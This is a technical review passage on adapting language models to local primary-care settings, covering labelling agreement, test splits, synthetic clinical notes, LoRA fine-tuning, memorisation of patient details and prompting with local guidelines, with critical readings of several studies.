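The practices can find out whether the rules work by having two people label the same requests independently. The share of labels on which they agree can be misleading. If 5% of requests are urgent and two labellers each flag 5% at random, they will agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

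κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In *LusoClin*, Lopes and Félix (2026) asked doctors and medical students in Portugal to judge whether clinical notes were real or computer-generated. Two people judged each of 71 notes and agreed on 41, or 57.7%. But 72% of all their judgements were "computer-generated", so chance alone would have produced agreement on 59.5%. The judges therefore agreed no more often than chance would predict, with a kappa of −0.04 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

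Lopes and Félix based the rest of that analysis on the 41 notes where the judges agreed. Dropping disputed cases is common, but in a test set it removes the hardest ones and makes a model look better than it is. Under the Rwandan plan, twelve GPs work in panels of three and discuss each diagnosis until they agree. The panels first practise on ten simulated cases. Each doctor reviews a consultation alone before the discussion, so that the most confident one doesn't decide for everybody.

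### Poor practice in the labels

The six practices could avoid most of this work by labelling a request as urgent if their phone records show that someone called the patient that day. But these labels record what the staff did, which is not always what they should have done. Staff may have called fewer people on busy Mondays, or prioritised patients who complained over those who apologised for bothering the doctor. A model trained on these labels could learn that an apology makes a request less urgent.

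Testing the model on the same kind of labels would hide the error. Suppose 100 requests were truly urgent and the practices called only 70 of those patients the same day. A model that flagged exactly those 70 would appear to have perfect sensitivity, though it missed 30 urgent cases. A better model that flagged all 100 would appear to raise 30 false alarms.

It is safer to record what happened and what should have happened as two separate labels. The Rwandan panels similarly decide whether each patient needed a referral without treating the health worker's decision as the right answer, then judge again using information from a follow-up five or fourteen days later. The first judgement is a fairer test of the health worker and the model, because both had only the information from the consultation. The second can take account of an illness that nobody suspected at the time.

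Some departures from the textbook are correct. Songsiritat gives the example of a major heart attack, which a city hospital in Australia can treat at once by opening the artery with a stent. In a remote area, the right treatment is a clot-dissolving drug and transport to hospital. A labeller from the city could easily mark the second plan as wrong. For this reason, the Rwandan doctors must have at least two years' clinical experience in the country, and they rate whether GPT-4's plans suit the resources that health workers have.

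Local labellers may share the habits that need correcting. If all six practices prescribe too many antibiotics for sore throats, their doctors could agree almost perfectly on the labels, with a kappa close to 1, and still be wrong. Comparing a sample of their labels with a written guideline, or with the judgement of a doctor from elsewhere, would reveal this.

### Holding back a later period and a whole clinic

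Before anyone trains a model, the practices should set aside some data for testing. One possible division is this:

| | First 18 months | Last 6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Five practices | Training, with some patients held back | Test of a later period |
| Sixth practice | Test of a new practice | Test of both together |

If the model does well on the held-back patients but badly on the later period, something has changed over time, such as the form patients fill in. If it does badly only at the sixth practice, the cause is more likely to be that practice's patients or wording. A random split of all the requests would show neither problem. The New York readmission study shows how much the choice of test period can matter.

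Patients who write in often may have messages on both sides of this division. If a woman describes her migraines in both periods, the model may rely on what it learned about her in training instead of judging the new request. The practices should therefore exclude her messages from either the training data or the test data.

A single held-back practice may also have too few urgent requests to estimate sensitivity precisely. If it supplies 400 labelled requests and 5% are urgent, the test contains only 20 urgent ones. A model that found 18 of them would have a measured sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 97%.

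The team also has to avoid using the test data while it is still making changes, or it will gradually fit the model to the test. Menon and colleagues reserve the first 10 to 20 transcripts for adjusting GPT-4's prompt and exclude them from the main results.

### Synthetic notes as a substitute

Because real notes are hard to obtain, some researchers have used language models to write synthetic ones. Songsiritat, an Australian GP, used GPT-5 to produce the 500 general practice notes in SynGP500. Simple prompts tend to yield repetitive notes, so the prompts varied the setting, from city clinics to remote outreach visits, and gave each imaginary GP a writing style, with typos and abbreviations. A language model then flagged possible serious errors, and Songsiritat corrected the real ones.

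Songsiritat chose the conditions from the national training curriculum for GPs and weighted them using BEACH, a long-running survey of Australian general practice. The notes match the survey well for many common reasons for a visit, such as coughs, which account for 3.6% of the notes and 4.1% of real consultations. But depression is twice as common in the notes (2.6% against 1.3%). The "other" category makes up 40.4% of real consultations and only 28.1% of the notes, so the collection underrepresents the miscellaneous problems that make up much of a GP's work. It also has no notes on child patients.

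The synthetic notes are far longer than some real ones. Songsiritat reports an average of 606 words, although the stated total of 245,271 words works out at about 491 per note. The Dutch asthma patients' notes averaged about eleven words. The shortest synthetic note, at 213 words, is two-thirds as long as a full year of notes for the median Dutch patient in that group. Australian GPs may write more than Dutch ones, but Songsiritat also deliberately favoured notes with plenty of content over the briefest ones.

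To see whether the notes were useful, Songsiritat trained MedCAT, a program that finds medical terms in text and links them to SNOMED CT codes. These are the F1 scores before and after training:

| What counts as correct | Before | Best result after |
|---|---|---|
| Right words and exact code | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Right words and similar type of concept | 0.61 | 0.70 |

Songsiritat emphasises the second row, where a program that found the word "impetigo" but gave it the code for a different skin disease could still be marked correct, because both are disorders. The gain in exact codes was about half as large, and it shrank when training continued beyond one pass through the notes.

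The test used only 19 fictional notes, with 648 marked terms. Songsiritat wrote and labelled all of them and also supplied 664 abbreviations for the program's dictionary, so some of the improvement may come from learning how one doctor writes. Songsiritat plans a test on real notes, which requires ethics approval.

LusoClin is much larger, with 54,518 synthetic notes in European Portuguese. Lopes and Félix fine-tuned a small Llama 3.2 model on 1,000 Brazilian clinical notes and 281 neurology cases from Portugal. They then used it to generate 100,000 notes, including nursing notes and discharge summaries, which took almost 18 days on one machine. Although the prompt specified European Portuguese, a language classifier initially labelled only 32% of the notes as European, presumably because most of the training examples were Brazilian. The output therefore had the same mismatch that the dataset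 was meant to correct. Replacing Brazilian expressions raised the share to 57%, and the researchers discarded the rest. These replacements would not have removed any Brazilian clinical habits described in the notes.

When both judges agreed about a LusoClin note, they thought it was real only 9% of the time. They complained of medical errors, missing information and nonsense. But they also thought four of the six real notes on which they agreed were not real, so their opinion is a poor guide to realism. They also judged an earlier version of the notes, before the researchers corrected the language.

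Whether synthetic notes are less varied than real ones depends on the measure. LusoClin's notes were more varied than the real Brazilian notes when measured by the similarity of their embeddings, but the real notes varied more in their number of sentences, as expected given that the prompt always asked for ten. The synthetic notes were also easier for two Portuguese language models to predict, with perplexities of 68 and 29, compared with 83 and 37 for the real notes. Lopes and Félix treat this as a sign of quality, but it could equally mean that the synthetic notes lack the odd abbreviations and broken phrases that make real notes difficult. Songsiritat had no real notes to compare with SynGP500.

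Synthetic notes can also leak private information if the model repeats what it learned from real ones. Lopes and Félix checked for this by averaging the similarity between synthetic and real notes, and the average was low. But one copied note among a thousand would hardly change the average, so they should have looked for the closest match to each note. The risk is small here because the source notes were already anonymous, but a practice that generated notes from its own records would need the stricter check.

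Neither project tested whether a model trained on its synthetic notes does better on real notes from a clinic. Until someone does, a practice waiting for permission to use real notes could try out its software and labelling rules on synthetic ones, and keep the real notes for the final test.

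## Fine-tuning on local records

A practice that has labelled some of its own records can use them to fine-tune an existing model. In most published attempts, this improved the model's performance on notes from the same place. It is less clear how many notes a practice needs, whether a stronger model would have improved as much, and what else a model learns from the records besides the task.

### Full fine-tuning and low-rank adaptation

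Most of a language model's parameters are in large tables of numbers called weight matrices. Full fine-tuning can change every number in these tables. For each number, the training program has to keep the next adjustment in memory, and usually two running averages of earlier adjustments, so training takes several times as much memory as running the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original matrix W0 unchanged and trains a small correction to it:

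W = W0 + (α/r)BA

Suppose W0 has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million numbers. If the rank r is 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 2 × 16 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many as W0. Their product BA is the same size as W0, so the two can be added.

Each row of A responds to one pattern in the input to that part of the model, and the matching column of B determines what to add to the output when the pattern appears. At rank 16, the correction can use only 16 such patterns per matrix. This is often enough, because the model can already process and generate text and needs only a limited change in behaviour.

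The constant α sets the strength of the correction. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) used LoRA to train a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model to write clinical notes, with r set to 8 and α to 32, so BA was multiplied by 4. *BaLoRA* (2026) explains that B usually starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. After training, the developer can permanently add the correction to W0, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original.

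*LoRA* (2021) introduced the method of the same name and reports that it cut the number of trained parameters in GPT-3 by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory needed by a factor of three. The method matched or outperformed full fine-tuning on four models, all of which are now old.

A variant called QLoRA saves more memory by storing W0 less precisely, for example with 4 bits per number instead of 16. This shrinks a model with 27 billion parameters from 54 gigabytes to about 14, small enough to fit on one workstation graphics card.

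### Training on one country's notes and testing on another's

In *Evaluating large language models for clinical note processing*, Hasheminasab, Jamil and colleagues (2026) tested what local fine-tuning adds by training models on notes from the United States and testing them on notes from Pakistan, and vice versa. The Pakistani notes were hospital records from the Shaukat Khanum Memorial Cancer Hospital, whose network covers 70 cities. The researchers drew 200 notes at random, one per patient. Of these, 150 were SOAP notes, whose four-part layout resembles the Dutch SOEP, and 50 were discharge summaries. Six clinicians labelled the notes and settled disagreements by majority vote.

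In the simpler of two labelling tasks, a model had to mark every medical problem, test and treatment in a note. The US data for this task came from the 2010 i2b2 challenge. The researchers took four older medical models with 107 to 354 million parameters and fine-tuned one copy of each on the US notes and another on the Pakistani notes. They also tested GPT-3.5 without fine-tuning. These are the F1 scores:

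| Model | Trained on US notes, tested on US notes | Trained on US notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani notes, tested on Pakistani notes | Trained on Pakistani notes, tested on US notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMegatron | 0.87 | 0.71 | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| BioBERT | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.59 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.87 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| GatorTron | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

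BioMegatron scored 16 points lower on Pakistani notes than on US notes, and training on local notes recovered 12 of those points. But the locally trained copy scored only 0.58 on US notes, so a model trained only on a practice's own notes may perform poorly on letters from hospitals elsewhere. Training on both sets of notes together might have avoided this problem, but the researchers don't report trying it.

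The results were similar when the models answered questions about notes. BioMegatron's score for overlap with the expected wording fell from 0.95 on US notes to 0.60 on Pakistani ones, and local training raised it to 0.88.

Some of these gains may have come from learning the labellers' habits rather than the hospital's language. Suppose the US labellers marked the whole phrase "severe chest pain" as a problem, while the Pakistani clinicians marked only "chest pain". A model trained on US labels would score lower in Pakistan even if it interpreted the note correctly, and local training would teach it to leave out "severe". The researchers could have measured this effect by asking their six clinicians to relabel a sample of the US notes. Without that check, it is unclear how much of the 12-point gain would help a doctor.

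GPT-3.5 had the opposite pattern, scoring 0.91 on the Pakistani notes and 0.77 on the US ones without any fine-tuning. Hasheminasab and colleagues suggest that its broader training text made it less sensitive to differences in style, though they call this speculative. If the scores are comparable, an untuned general model, now very old, beat four medical models trained on the hospital's own notes.

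GPT-3.5's scores may not be comparable with those of the other models. Its recall is identical to its accuracy on both sets of notes, which isn't true of the others. This happens when a program weights each label's score by how common the label is when averaging. If that average included the many words that belong to no medical concept, it would count the ones GPT-3.5 correctly left unlabeled as successes. On a harder task with nine labels for details such as drug names, doses and side effects, three of the four locally trained models scored 0.90 or 0.91 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.89.

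The paper also has some inconsistencies. The methods section gives an 80/20 split of the local notes between training and testing, but a table gives 60% for training, 10% for validation and 30% for testing, so the test set could have had 40 notes or 60. On the nine-label task, GatorTron and ClinicalBERT have identical results for US training and Pakistani testing, to four decimal places and including the confidence intervals, so one set is probably a copying error. The abstract gives the improvement from local training as 7.5% to 15%, but GatorTron gained 20 points on the simpler task. These inconsistencies don't change the overall finding that all four models lost accuracy when tested on data from the other country.

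Performance can fall even more when the training and test notes both come from US hospitals. In *CLIFT*, Pal (2023) fine-tuned 12 older models on emrQA, the set of template questions about US hospital notes, and tested them on 7,500 new questions about MIMIC notes. The new questions covered heart disease, medication, obesity, smoking and cancer. Pal wrote most of them with the same templates, but F1 still fell by between 44% and 73%. The best scores on the medication, heart disease and obesity questions were only 0.25, 0.30 and 0.20.

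The way the datasets were built probably explains part of these large losses between two sets of American hospital notes. For example, a model that learned from emrQA to copy whole lines would do badly on answers chosen differently. Pal did not fine-tune any model on the new questions, so the study can't show how much of the loss fine-tuning could have recovered.

### Finding symptoms in primary-care notes

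Two studies used notes from general practices and outpatient clinics. *Comparison of local large language models for extraction of signs and symptoms* (Spiero, Rijk and colleagues, 2026) used the notes of 2,000 patients aged 40 or over who had seen a general practitioner around Utrecht in the Netherlands about a lower respiratory tract infection. Models had to classify each of nine signs and symptoms, such as fever or crackling sounds in the lungs, as recorded present, recorded absent or not mentioned in the note.

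MedRoBERTa.nl and RobBERT are two Dutch models of the older BERT type. MedRoBERTa.nl was pretrained on medical text, and RobBERT on a larger amount of general text. After fine-tuning on 1,600 local examples, MedRoBERTa.nl had an average F1 score of 0.74 and RobBERT had 0.69. With 200 examples, MedRoBERTa.nl scored between 0.27 and 0.47, depending on the symptom. Performance generally levelled off at about 800 examples.

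Scores varied widely around the averages, and MedRoBERTa.nl's ranged from 0.56 on the worst symptom to 0.87 on the best. The rarest symptom was confusion, an important warning sign in an older person with a chest infection. The notes mentioned it for 3.1% of patients and recorded it as present for 1%, or about 20 people. At that rate, a training set of 1,600 notes would contain about 16 examples of a confused patient, and one of 800 would contain eight. Scores for confusion did not improve as the training set grew. A practice that cares about a rare symptom would do better to search its records for notes that mention it and label those than to label another thousand at random.

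Spiero and colleagues also tried to make the two models follow written instructions, to avoid having to label local notes. They attached a text-generating component from another model to each one and trained both combined models on more than 100,000 HealthCareMagic dialogues that Google's software had translated into Dutch. They then gave each combined model a note and up to three worked examples. Both scored 0.08, mostly because each gave the same answer for every patient.

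Training on 1,600 local notes gave better results than training on 100,000 web dialogues, but this is weak evidence against general medical text because the two approaches differed in almost everything else too. The attached component had never been used with either model before, and three passes through the dialogues may not have been enough to make them work together. The dialogues also contain no examples of sorting notes into categories. A fairer comparison would use a model built to follow instructions.

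Yoshihara, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Structured Extraction of Infectious Disease–Related Information*, made that comparison in Japanese primary care. They collected notes from five outpatient clinics about patients with a fever or a suspected infection, and three physicians labelled 773 of them. The models had to extract details such as temperature, symptoms, vaccination history and the date the illness began. The researchers used Google's Gemma 2 models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all from 2024. They either put 18 local examples in the prompt or fine-tuned a model on 500 local notes, then tested it on 151 others:

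| Method | Overall F1 | Vaccination | Date of onset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search rules written by physicians | 0.69 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 2B, examples in prompt | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuned | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 |
| Gemma 2 27B, examples in prompt | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 27B, fine-tuned with QLoRA | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, examples in prompt | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

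Fine-tuning raised the small model's score by 21 points and the large model's by 4. The fine-tuned small model still scored lower than the large model did without fine-tuning, when given examples in its prompt. A clinic with the hardware to run the large model could therefore get better results by prompting it with examples than by fine-tuning the small one. The difference between the best fine-tuned model and Claude was not statistically significant. Yoshihara and colleagues see this as encouraging because the fine-tuned model can run on a clinic's own computers, so patient data doesn't have to leave the clinic.

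The study also shows how narrow a local dataset can be. About 80% of the notes mentioned COVID-19, and because the researchers did not select notes for labeling at random, some of the five clinics contributed almost no notes. The test notes came from different patients but the same clinics, so this is internal validation. On the 31 test notes that did not concern COVID-19, the fine-tuned model scored 0.89 and Claude 0.74, a large difference based on very few notes.

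Some mistakes came from ambiguous notes. "Diarrhea, nausea negative" could mean that the patient had neither symptom, or had diarrhoea without nausea. The researchers say that even experts would struggle to agree on what such phrases mean. More training can teach a model what a phrase usually means at a particular clinic, but only if the doctors there use it consistently.

### How many labelled notes are enough

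The 800 notes in the Dutch study and the 500 in the Japanese one are encouraging for a small group of practices. *Autonomous International Classification of Diseases Coding Using Pretrained Language Models* reports that performance in assigning diagnosis codes to medical records levelled off at about 500 examples.

Other tasks need far more training examples. In *Scalable Approach to Consumer Wearable Postmarket Surveillance*, a classifier of clinical notes scored an F1 of 0.48 with 600 training notes, 0.81 with 5,000 and 0.83 with 10,000. A model had labelled those notes, so the classifier may have needed the extra examples partly to average out labelling mistakes. Doctors' labels cost more, but fewer may be enough.

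A total such as 800 also says little about rare answers, as the results for confusion show.

A practice can work out how many labelled notes it needs by training on subsets of its data. *Sample Size Considerations for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Named Entity Recognition* did this with 2,500 random training sets of one to 200 conflict-of-interest statements. A practice could use far fewer training sets, for example several each of 200, 400 and 600 notes, and test every model on the same held-back notes. If the score for the rarest important answer is still rising at 600 notes, more labelling is worthwhile, but if it has stopped rising, the money might be better spent on a stronger model.

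### Models that write like local clinicians

Researchers can score a model on extraction tasks by counting its correct answers. A model that writes replies or letters is harder to judge, because sounding like the local doctors is useful only if the content is also correct.

Liu, McCoy and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages*, fine-tuned a model on the largest local primary-care collection of any study described here. They used LoRA to train LLaMA-65B, an early open model from Meta, on 499,286 pairs of patient messages and replies from adult primary care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, and called the result CLAIR-Short. For a second version, CLAIR-Long, they added 5,000 questions from a health website, along with the doctors' answers, which GPT-3.5 had rewritten to be fuller and more sympathetic.

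Four primary care physicians then rated replies to ten messages without knowing their source. They rated CLAIR-Short's replies no differently from the real doctors', and leaned towards disagreeing that either would be a useful template. ChatGPT, which had no local training, had the highest ratings overall. CLAIR-Long came close, and scored significantly lower than ChatGPT only on how well it responded to the question.

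Fine-tuning on half a million local examples made the model write like a busy doctor, in about 200 characters, and 5,000 polished examples led it to write replies that raters preferred. Those preferences may not match what a clinic needs. ChatGPT-4's replies had a median length of 2,025 characters, and raters complained that ChatGPT's replies were too long and hard to read. The researchers also chose messages that needed little knowledge of the patient, which excluded most cases where local information would help.

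One of CLAIR-Short's best-rated replies answered a patient who suspected a bladder infection. It recommended a urine test and added, "I have placed an order for this". The model couldn't place orders, and had presumably learned the phrase from doctors who had just placed one. Liu and colleagues say they found no hallucinations, but if a doctor had sent that draft without ordering the test, the patient would have gone to the laboratory without an order.

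The model could also copy outdated prescribing. In one reply about antibiotics for a trip to Mexico, it suggested ciprofloxacin, although a current US guide for travellers recommended azithromycin as an alternative to that class of drug. In the training messages, the researchers found doctors who had departed from the guidelines, as well as patients who had asked for a particular drug or were allergic to azithromycin. A reply that was right for an allergic patient can teach a model to give other patients the wrong advice, especially if the allergy appears in the record but not in the message.

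In *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*, Hou, Bert and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write physician letters in the radiation oncology department of a German university hospital. They used QLoRA to fine-tune an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 14,479 of the department's letters, which took about 58 hours. The model wrote the body of each letter from the patient's diagnoses, history and planned treatment. Five physicians rated ten of the model's letters, giving average scores out of 4 of 2.9 for correctness, 2.8 for completeness, 3.3 for local style and 3.4 for practical benefit.

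The model learned some patterns that nobody intended to teach it. It supplied the clinic director's name and title, which were not in the input. Doctors there usually wrote a letter the day after seeing the patient, and when a letter was dated on a Monday, the model dated the consultation to the previous Friday. It also learned how one doctor wrote. If that doctor's input contained the words "recommended treatment", the model always wrote that the patient wanted time to think. If it contained "planned treatment", the model wrote that the patient had agreed.

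A model should not infer from a heading whether a patient has agreed to treatment, even though that shortcut would often be right. In the worst-rated letter, a woman with rectal cancer had refused internal radiotherapy. The model wrote that she had agreed to it, gave dates for the procedure, and invented a gynaecological examination that had found a large tumour. Hou and colleagues think that a doctor could check most letters within a minute. But an invented consent reads just like a real one, so a doctor who had not seen the patient would have no reason to question it.

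The facts in that case were not in the input, so more letters of the same kind would not have helped. The department would have to give the model notes from the consultation, or have it leave a gap for the doctor to fill in.

A third group, Morse, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), trained a model on clinicians' corrections. *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* describes software at Included Health, an American telehealth company that employs all of them. GPT-4o drafts a note from the recording of a visit, and the clinician edits it. The team fine-tuned BART, a small, older model, to make the usual edits, using about 130,000 pairs of drafts and edited notes. They used only the part of each note that describes the present illness.

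| Version of the text | Average length in characters | Similarity to the clinician's final text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o draft | 1,215 | 0.97 |
| Draft after BART's edits | 1,005 | 0.92 |
| Clinician's final text | 1,169 | – |

BART shortened the drafts by 17%, while the clinicians' final texts were only about 4% shorter. Morse and colleagues present BART's cut as a gain in conciseness, but its versions resembled the final texts less than the unedited drafts did. BART also removed some pertinent negatives that the drafts had included, such as symptoms the patient had denied. GPT-4 often left such negatives out of its summaries of British consultations.

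### Moving to another clinic or a newer model

The Pakistan study suggests that local training makes a model less useful elsewhere, but the loss can be much smaller than it was there. In *MedSlice*, Davis, Sounack and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 487 notes from breast cancer patients to find two sections of a progress note, the recent history and the assessment and plan. On notes from the same institution's gastrointestinal and neurological cancer clinics, the model's average F1 was about 0.92, while GPT-4o without fine-tuning scored 0.78 on one section and 0.79 on the other. On 50 notes from the University of California, San Francisco, the fine-tuned model scored 0.85.

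The drop may have been modest partly because the same nurse practitioner labelled both the training notes and the San Francisco notes, using the same written rules. Labelling habits therefore stayed nearly constant, unlike in the Pakistan study. Finding a section also transfers more easily than recognising every problem and treatment, because many clinicians use similar headings. Davis and colleagues did not run GPT-4o on the San Francisco notes, so it isn't known whether the fine-tuned model kept its lead there. All the notes came from academic medical centres, where notes averaged about 1,800 tokens, so the result is weak evidence about short notes from a general practice.

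The ability to predict outcomes may also transfer well, as Lang1's results in Boston suggest. In the New York readmission study, however, the two small hospitals did best with models fine-tuned only on their own notes.

Fine-tuned models also age. A LoRA correction fits only the W0 it was trained with, so when a better general model comes out, the practice has to train again or keep using the old one. Ronaghi, Stanwyck and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Adaptation of New-Generation LLMs using Legacy Clinical Models*, propose a way around this called cross-architecture proxy tuning. It measures how clinical training changed an old model's choice of the next word, and applies the same change to a new model. For each of the new model's 20 most probable next tokens, it calculates

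score = log p_new + α × (log p_old clinical − log p_old general)

and picks the token with the highest score. This α is separate from the one in LoRA, and the researchers set it to 1. Adding the difference between two logarithms then has the same effect as multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities.

Suppose the new model, writing a plan for pain relief, gives "agents" a probability of 0.5 and "analgesics" 0.3. Clinical training had raised the old model's probability for "analgesics" from 0.1 to 0.4, a ratio of 4, and lowered it for "agents" from 0.2 to 0.1, a ratio of 0.5. Multiplying the new model's probabilities by these ratios gives 1.2 for "analgesics" and 0.25 for "agents", so the method selects "analgesics". These probabilities are invented, but the researchers describe a case in which the method made this substitution.

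One study combined Qwen3-30B, a general model from 2025, with Me-LLaMA-13B, an older clinical model, and the Llama 2 model that Me-LLaMA was built on. The combination scored better than Qwen3 alone on eight of 12 measures across six tasks, often by a small margin. An automatic checker rated 71% of the combination's treatment plans as free of risk, compared with 63% for Qwen3 alone. For summaries of radiology reports, the combination did worse, with 57% rated free of risk compared with 65% for Qwen3 alone.

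Several tasks used MIMIC notes, and Me-LLaMA had trained on MIMIC, so the clinical model may have been contributing what it learned from one Boston hospital. This would appeal to a practice because it could in principle carry its own fine-tuning over to each new general model. Ronaghi and colleagues tested only US data and a general clinical model, so nobody knows whether the adjustment from a few hundred local notes would carry over. The method also requires running three models at once, which would be difficult for a practice that already has trouble running one.

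### Patient records in the model's parameters

The German model could name the clinic's director because it had memorised the name from the training letters. It could have memorised patients' names in the same way, since the team had left them in the 14,479 letters. The team warns that someone might be able to extract private information from the model if the hospital shared it.

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, measured this risk at Yale. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 to suggest diagnoses, using 10,000 hospital inpatient records in which they deliberately left the identifying details. The share of the 2,000 test patients for whom its first suggestion was right rose from 48.6% to 54.8%, an increase of about 124 patients.

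The researchers then gave the model part of each training record and had it continue the text. In 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 identifying details that they could match to the original records: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. Some of the names may belong to staff, since the paper's example is a doctor's signature on a report. The model reproduced training text more often when the prompt was longer, repeating 30 consecutive tokens in 2.3% of cases with a 50-token prompt and 28% with a 500-token prompt. The untuned model also did so in 7% of cases with 500-token prompts, probably because parts of many notes are standard text.

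Removing identifiers before training would give only partial protection. The researchers read 200 outputs that closely resembled the original records and found 30 identifying details that their detection software had missed, plus 98 pieces of sensitive information that such software doesn't look for, including alcohol and drug problems, family deaths and unusual treatments. Training for less time would limit memorisation but also reduce diagnostic accuracy. In a medical version of Llama 3, memorisation had already increased substantially by the third or fourth pass through the records, while accuracy kept rising until the seventh.

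These experiments show what a model can reveal to someone who already has part of a patient's record, so the figures are a poor estimate of the risk in ordinary use. The risk is greatest when people outside the clinic can query the model freely or obtain its parameters. It also depends on what the model can output. The Dutch symptom classifiers can output only "present", "absent" or "not recorded", so users can't prompt them for a name, but a model that writes letters or replies to patients can produce any text it has memorised. If several practices want to share a writing model trained on their records, they should control access to it as strictly as to the records themselves.

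## General models with local context in primary-care clinics

A clinic can also leave the model as it is and supply local information with each question, such as a page of the national guideline, a list of the drugs in its pharmacy or a sentence about which infections are common nearby. This requires no training examples or access to the model's parameters, so it works with commercial models that the clinic can reach only over the internet.

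### Prompting and retrieval

A language model calculates the probability of each possible answer y given all the text in its prompt. If x is the patient's note and c is the local information, adding c to the prompt changes this probability from p(y|x) to p(y|x,c) without changing the model's parameters. The layers that let "10 mg" affect how the model interprets "MS" also let a guideline at the top of the prompt affect the answer.

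Suppose a model trained on guidelines from many countries is asked which antibiotic to give a woman with a urinary infection. It gives cotrimoxazole a probability of 0.5 and nitrofurantoin 0.4. If the prompt states that local doctors should try nitrofurantoin first, the probabilities might become 0.05 and 0.9. When the guideline changes, someone at the clinic can edit the prompt, whereas a fine-tuned model would need new training examples with new answers.

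A national guideline can run to hundreds of pages, which is a lot to send with every note. Retrieval picks out the relevant part. Software divides the guideline into passages, computes an embedding for each passage and for the note, and compares the note's embedding, a, with each passage's, b:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. If the note's embedding is (0.6, 0.8), a passage on urinary infections at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.96 and a passage on asthma at (1, 0) scores 0.6. The software copies the highest-scoring passages into the prompt, and the model answers as before.

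The search can fail for the same reasons as the answer. A note reading "pen allergic, rash, dysuria" might bring up passages on skin disease and miss the one on urinary infections. The model would then rely on what it learned in pretraining, and its reply would not show that the guideline was missing.

### What Penda Health told GPT-4o

The most detailed public example of a localised prompt comes from Penda Health, a private network of primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship, see most of the patients. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends their notes to GPT-4o, a general OpenAI model from 2024, and shows them its comments. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, print the prompts for the tool's second version. Penda used neither fine-tuning nor retrieval, and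 wrote all the local information into the prompts. These are some of the instructions, paraphrased:

| Instruction to GPT-4o | Local difference |
|---|---|
| Zefcolin is a cough syrup, not a cephalosporin antibiotic | Drug name |
| Nitrofurantoin and cephalosporins are first-line drugs for urinary infections in adults; cotrimoxazole is not, because of its use in managing tuberculosis | Guideline |
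| Consider local disease patterns, but don't overemphasise tropical diseases | Disease frequency |
| Don't call a test missing if only a larger facility would do it | Resources |
| Don't expect a blood pressure reading for children under 12 | Equipment and record-keeping |

The first instruction helps with terminology. Many cephalosporins have names beginning with "cef", so a model that infers a drug's class from part of its name could easily mistake Zefcolin for a cephalosporin. The second instruction deals with concept shift. Prompting suits this kind of shift best because the local rule is already in writing.

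The instruction on disease patterns addresses label shift only loosely because it contains no frequencies. A clinic could add that malaria causes 40% of the fevers it sees, but the model might not combine that figure with the patient's findings as Bayes' rule requires.

A prompt can also cover only the differences that somebody has noticed. Fine-tuning can pick up habits that nobody has listed, though some may be harmful, as with the German model that inferred consent from a heading. A doctor can read a prompt and correct it. Penda can also move the same prompts to a newer model, which isn't possible with a LoRA correction.

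The Rwandan and Kenyan studies below measured how well a model performed in a local setting. They did not test the same model on the same cases with and without local information in the prompt, so they do not show how much that information helped.

### Questions from Rwandan community health workers

*Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (Rutunda, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a test built from questions that health workers might ask. Over three weeks, 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts recorded questions in Kinyarwanda about typical patients. The workers composed these accounts for the dataset, whereas the planned Rwandan recordings would capture consultations. Nurses rejected 1,534 of the 7,143 submissions for reasons such as inaudible speech or missing information that a clinician would need, leaving 5,609 questions,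 of which 1,133 concerned malaria.

Rwandan general practitioners and senior nurses answered the questions, as did five models. Six senior doctors then scored the answers to a random 524 questions from 1 to 5 on 11 criteria, including local context, the likelihood of harm and its possible extent. The researchers dropped 18 questions on which the doctors could not settle their differences. On the questions in English, the models' average scores were these:

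| Model | Mean score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2 Flash | 4.56 |
| GPT-4o | 4.53 |
| o3-mini | 4.49 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4.16 |
| Meditron-70B | 3.99 |

All five models outscored the local clinicians on every criterion. Gemini led the general practitioners by 0.38 to 1.10 points across the criteria, which included local context and safety as well as medical knowledge. Meditron, the only medical model, came last among the five. It is also older than the others, so its score is weak evidence about whether medical training helped it.

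The clinicians lost the most points for leaving things out. General practitioners scored 3.38 for including important information but 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant content. Rutunda and colleagues note that the evaluators seemed to prefer the models' long, structured replies to the clinicians' brief ones. Health workers might not share this preference while treating a sick child.

The doctors assessed everything in Kinyarwanda for 105 questions. Meditron's output was unusable, and the other four models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English. The English questions were different, so part of that small drop could come from the sample. The paper also includes DeepSeek R1 in the Kinyarwanda results, although its methods section describes the model as unable to work in the language.

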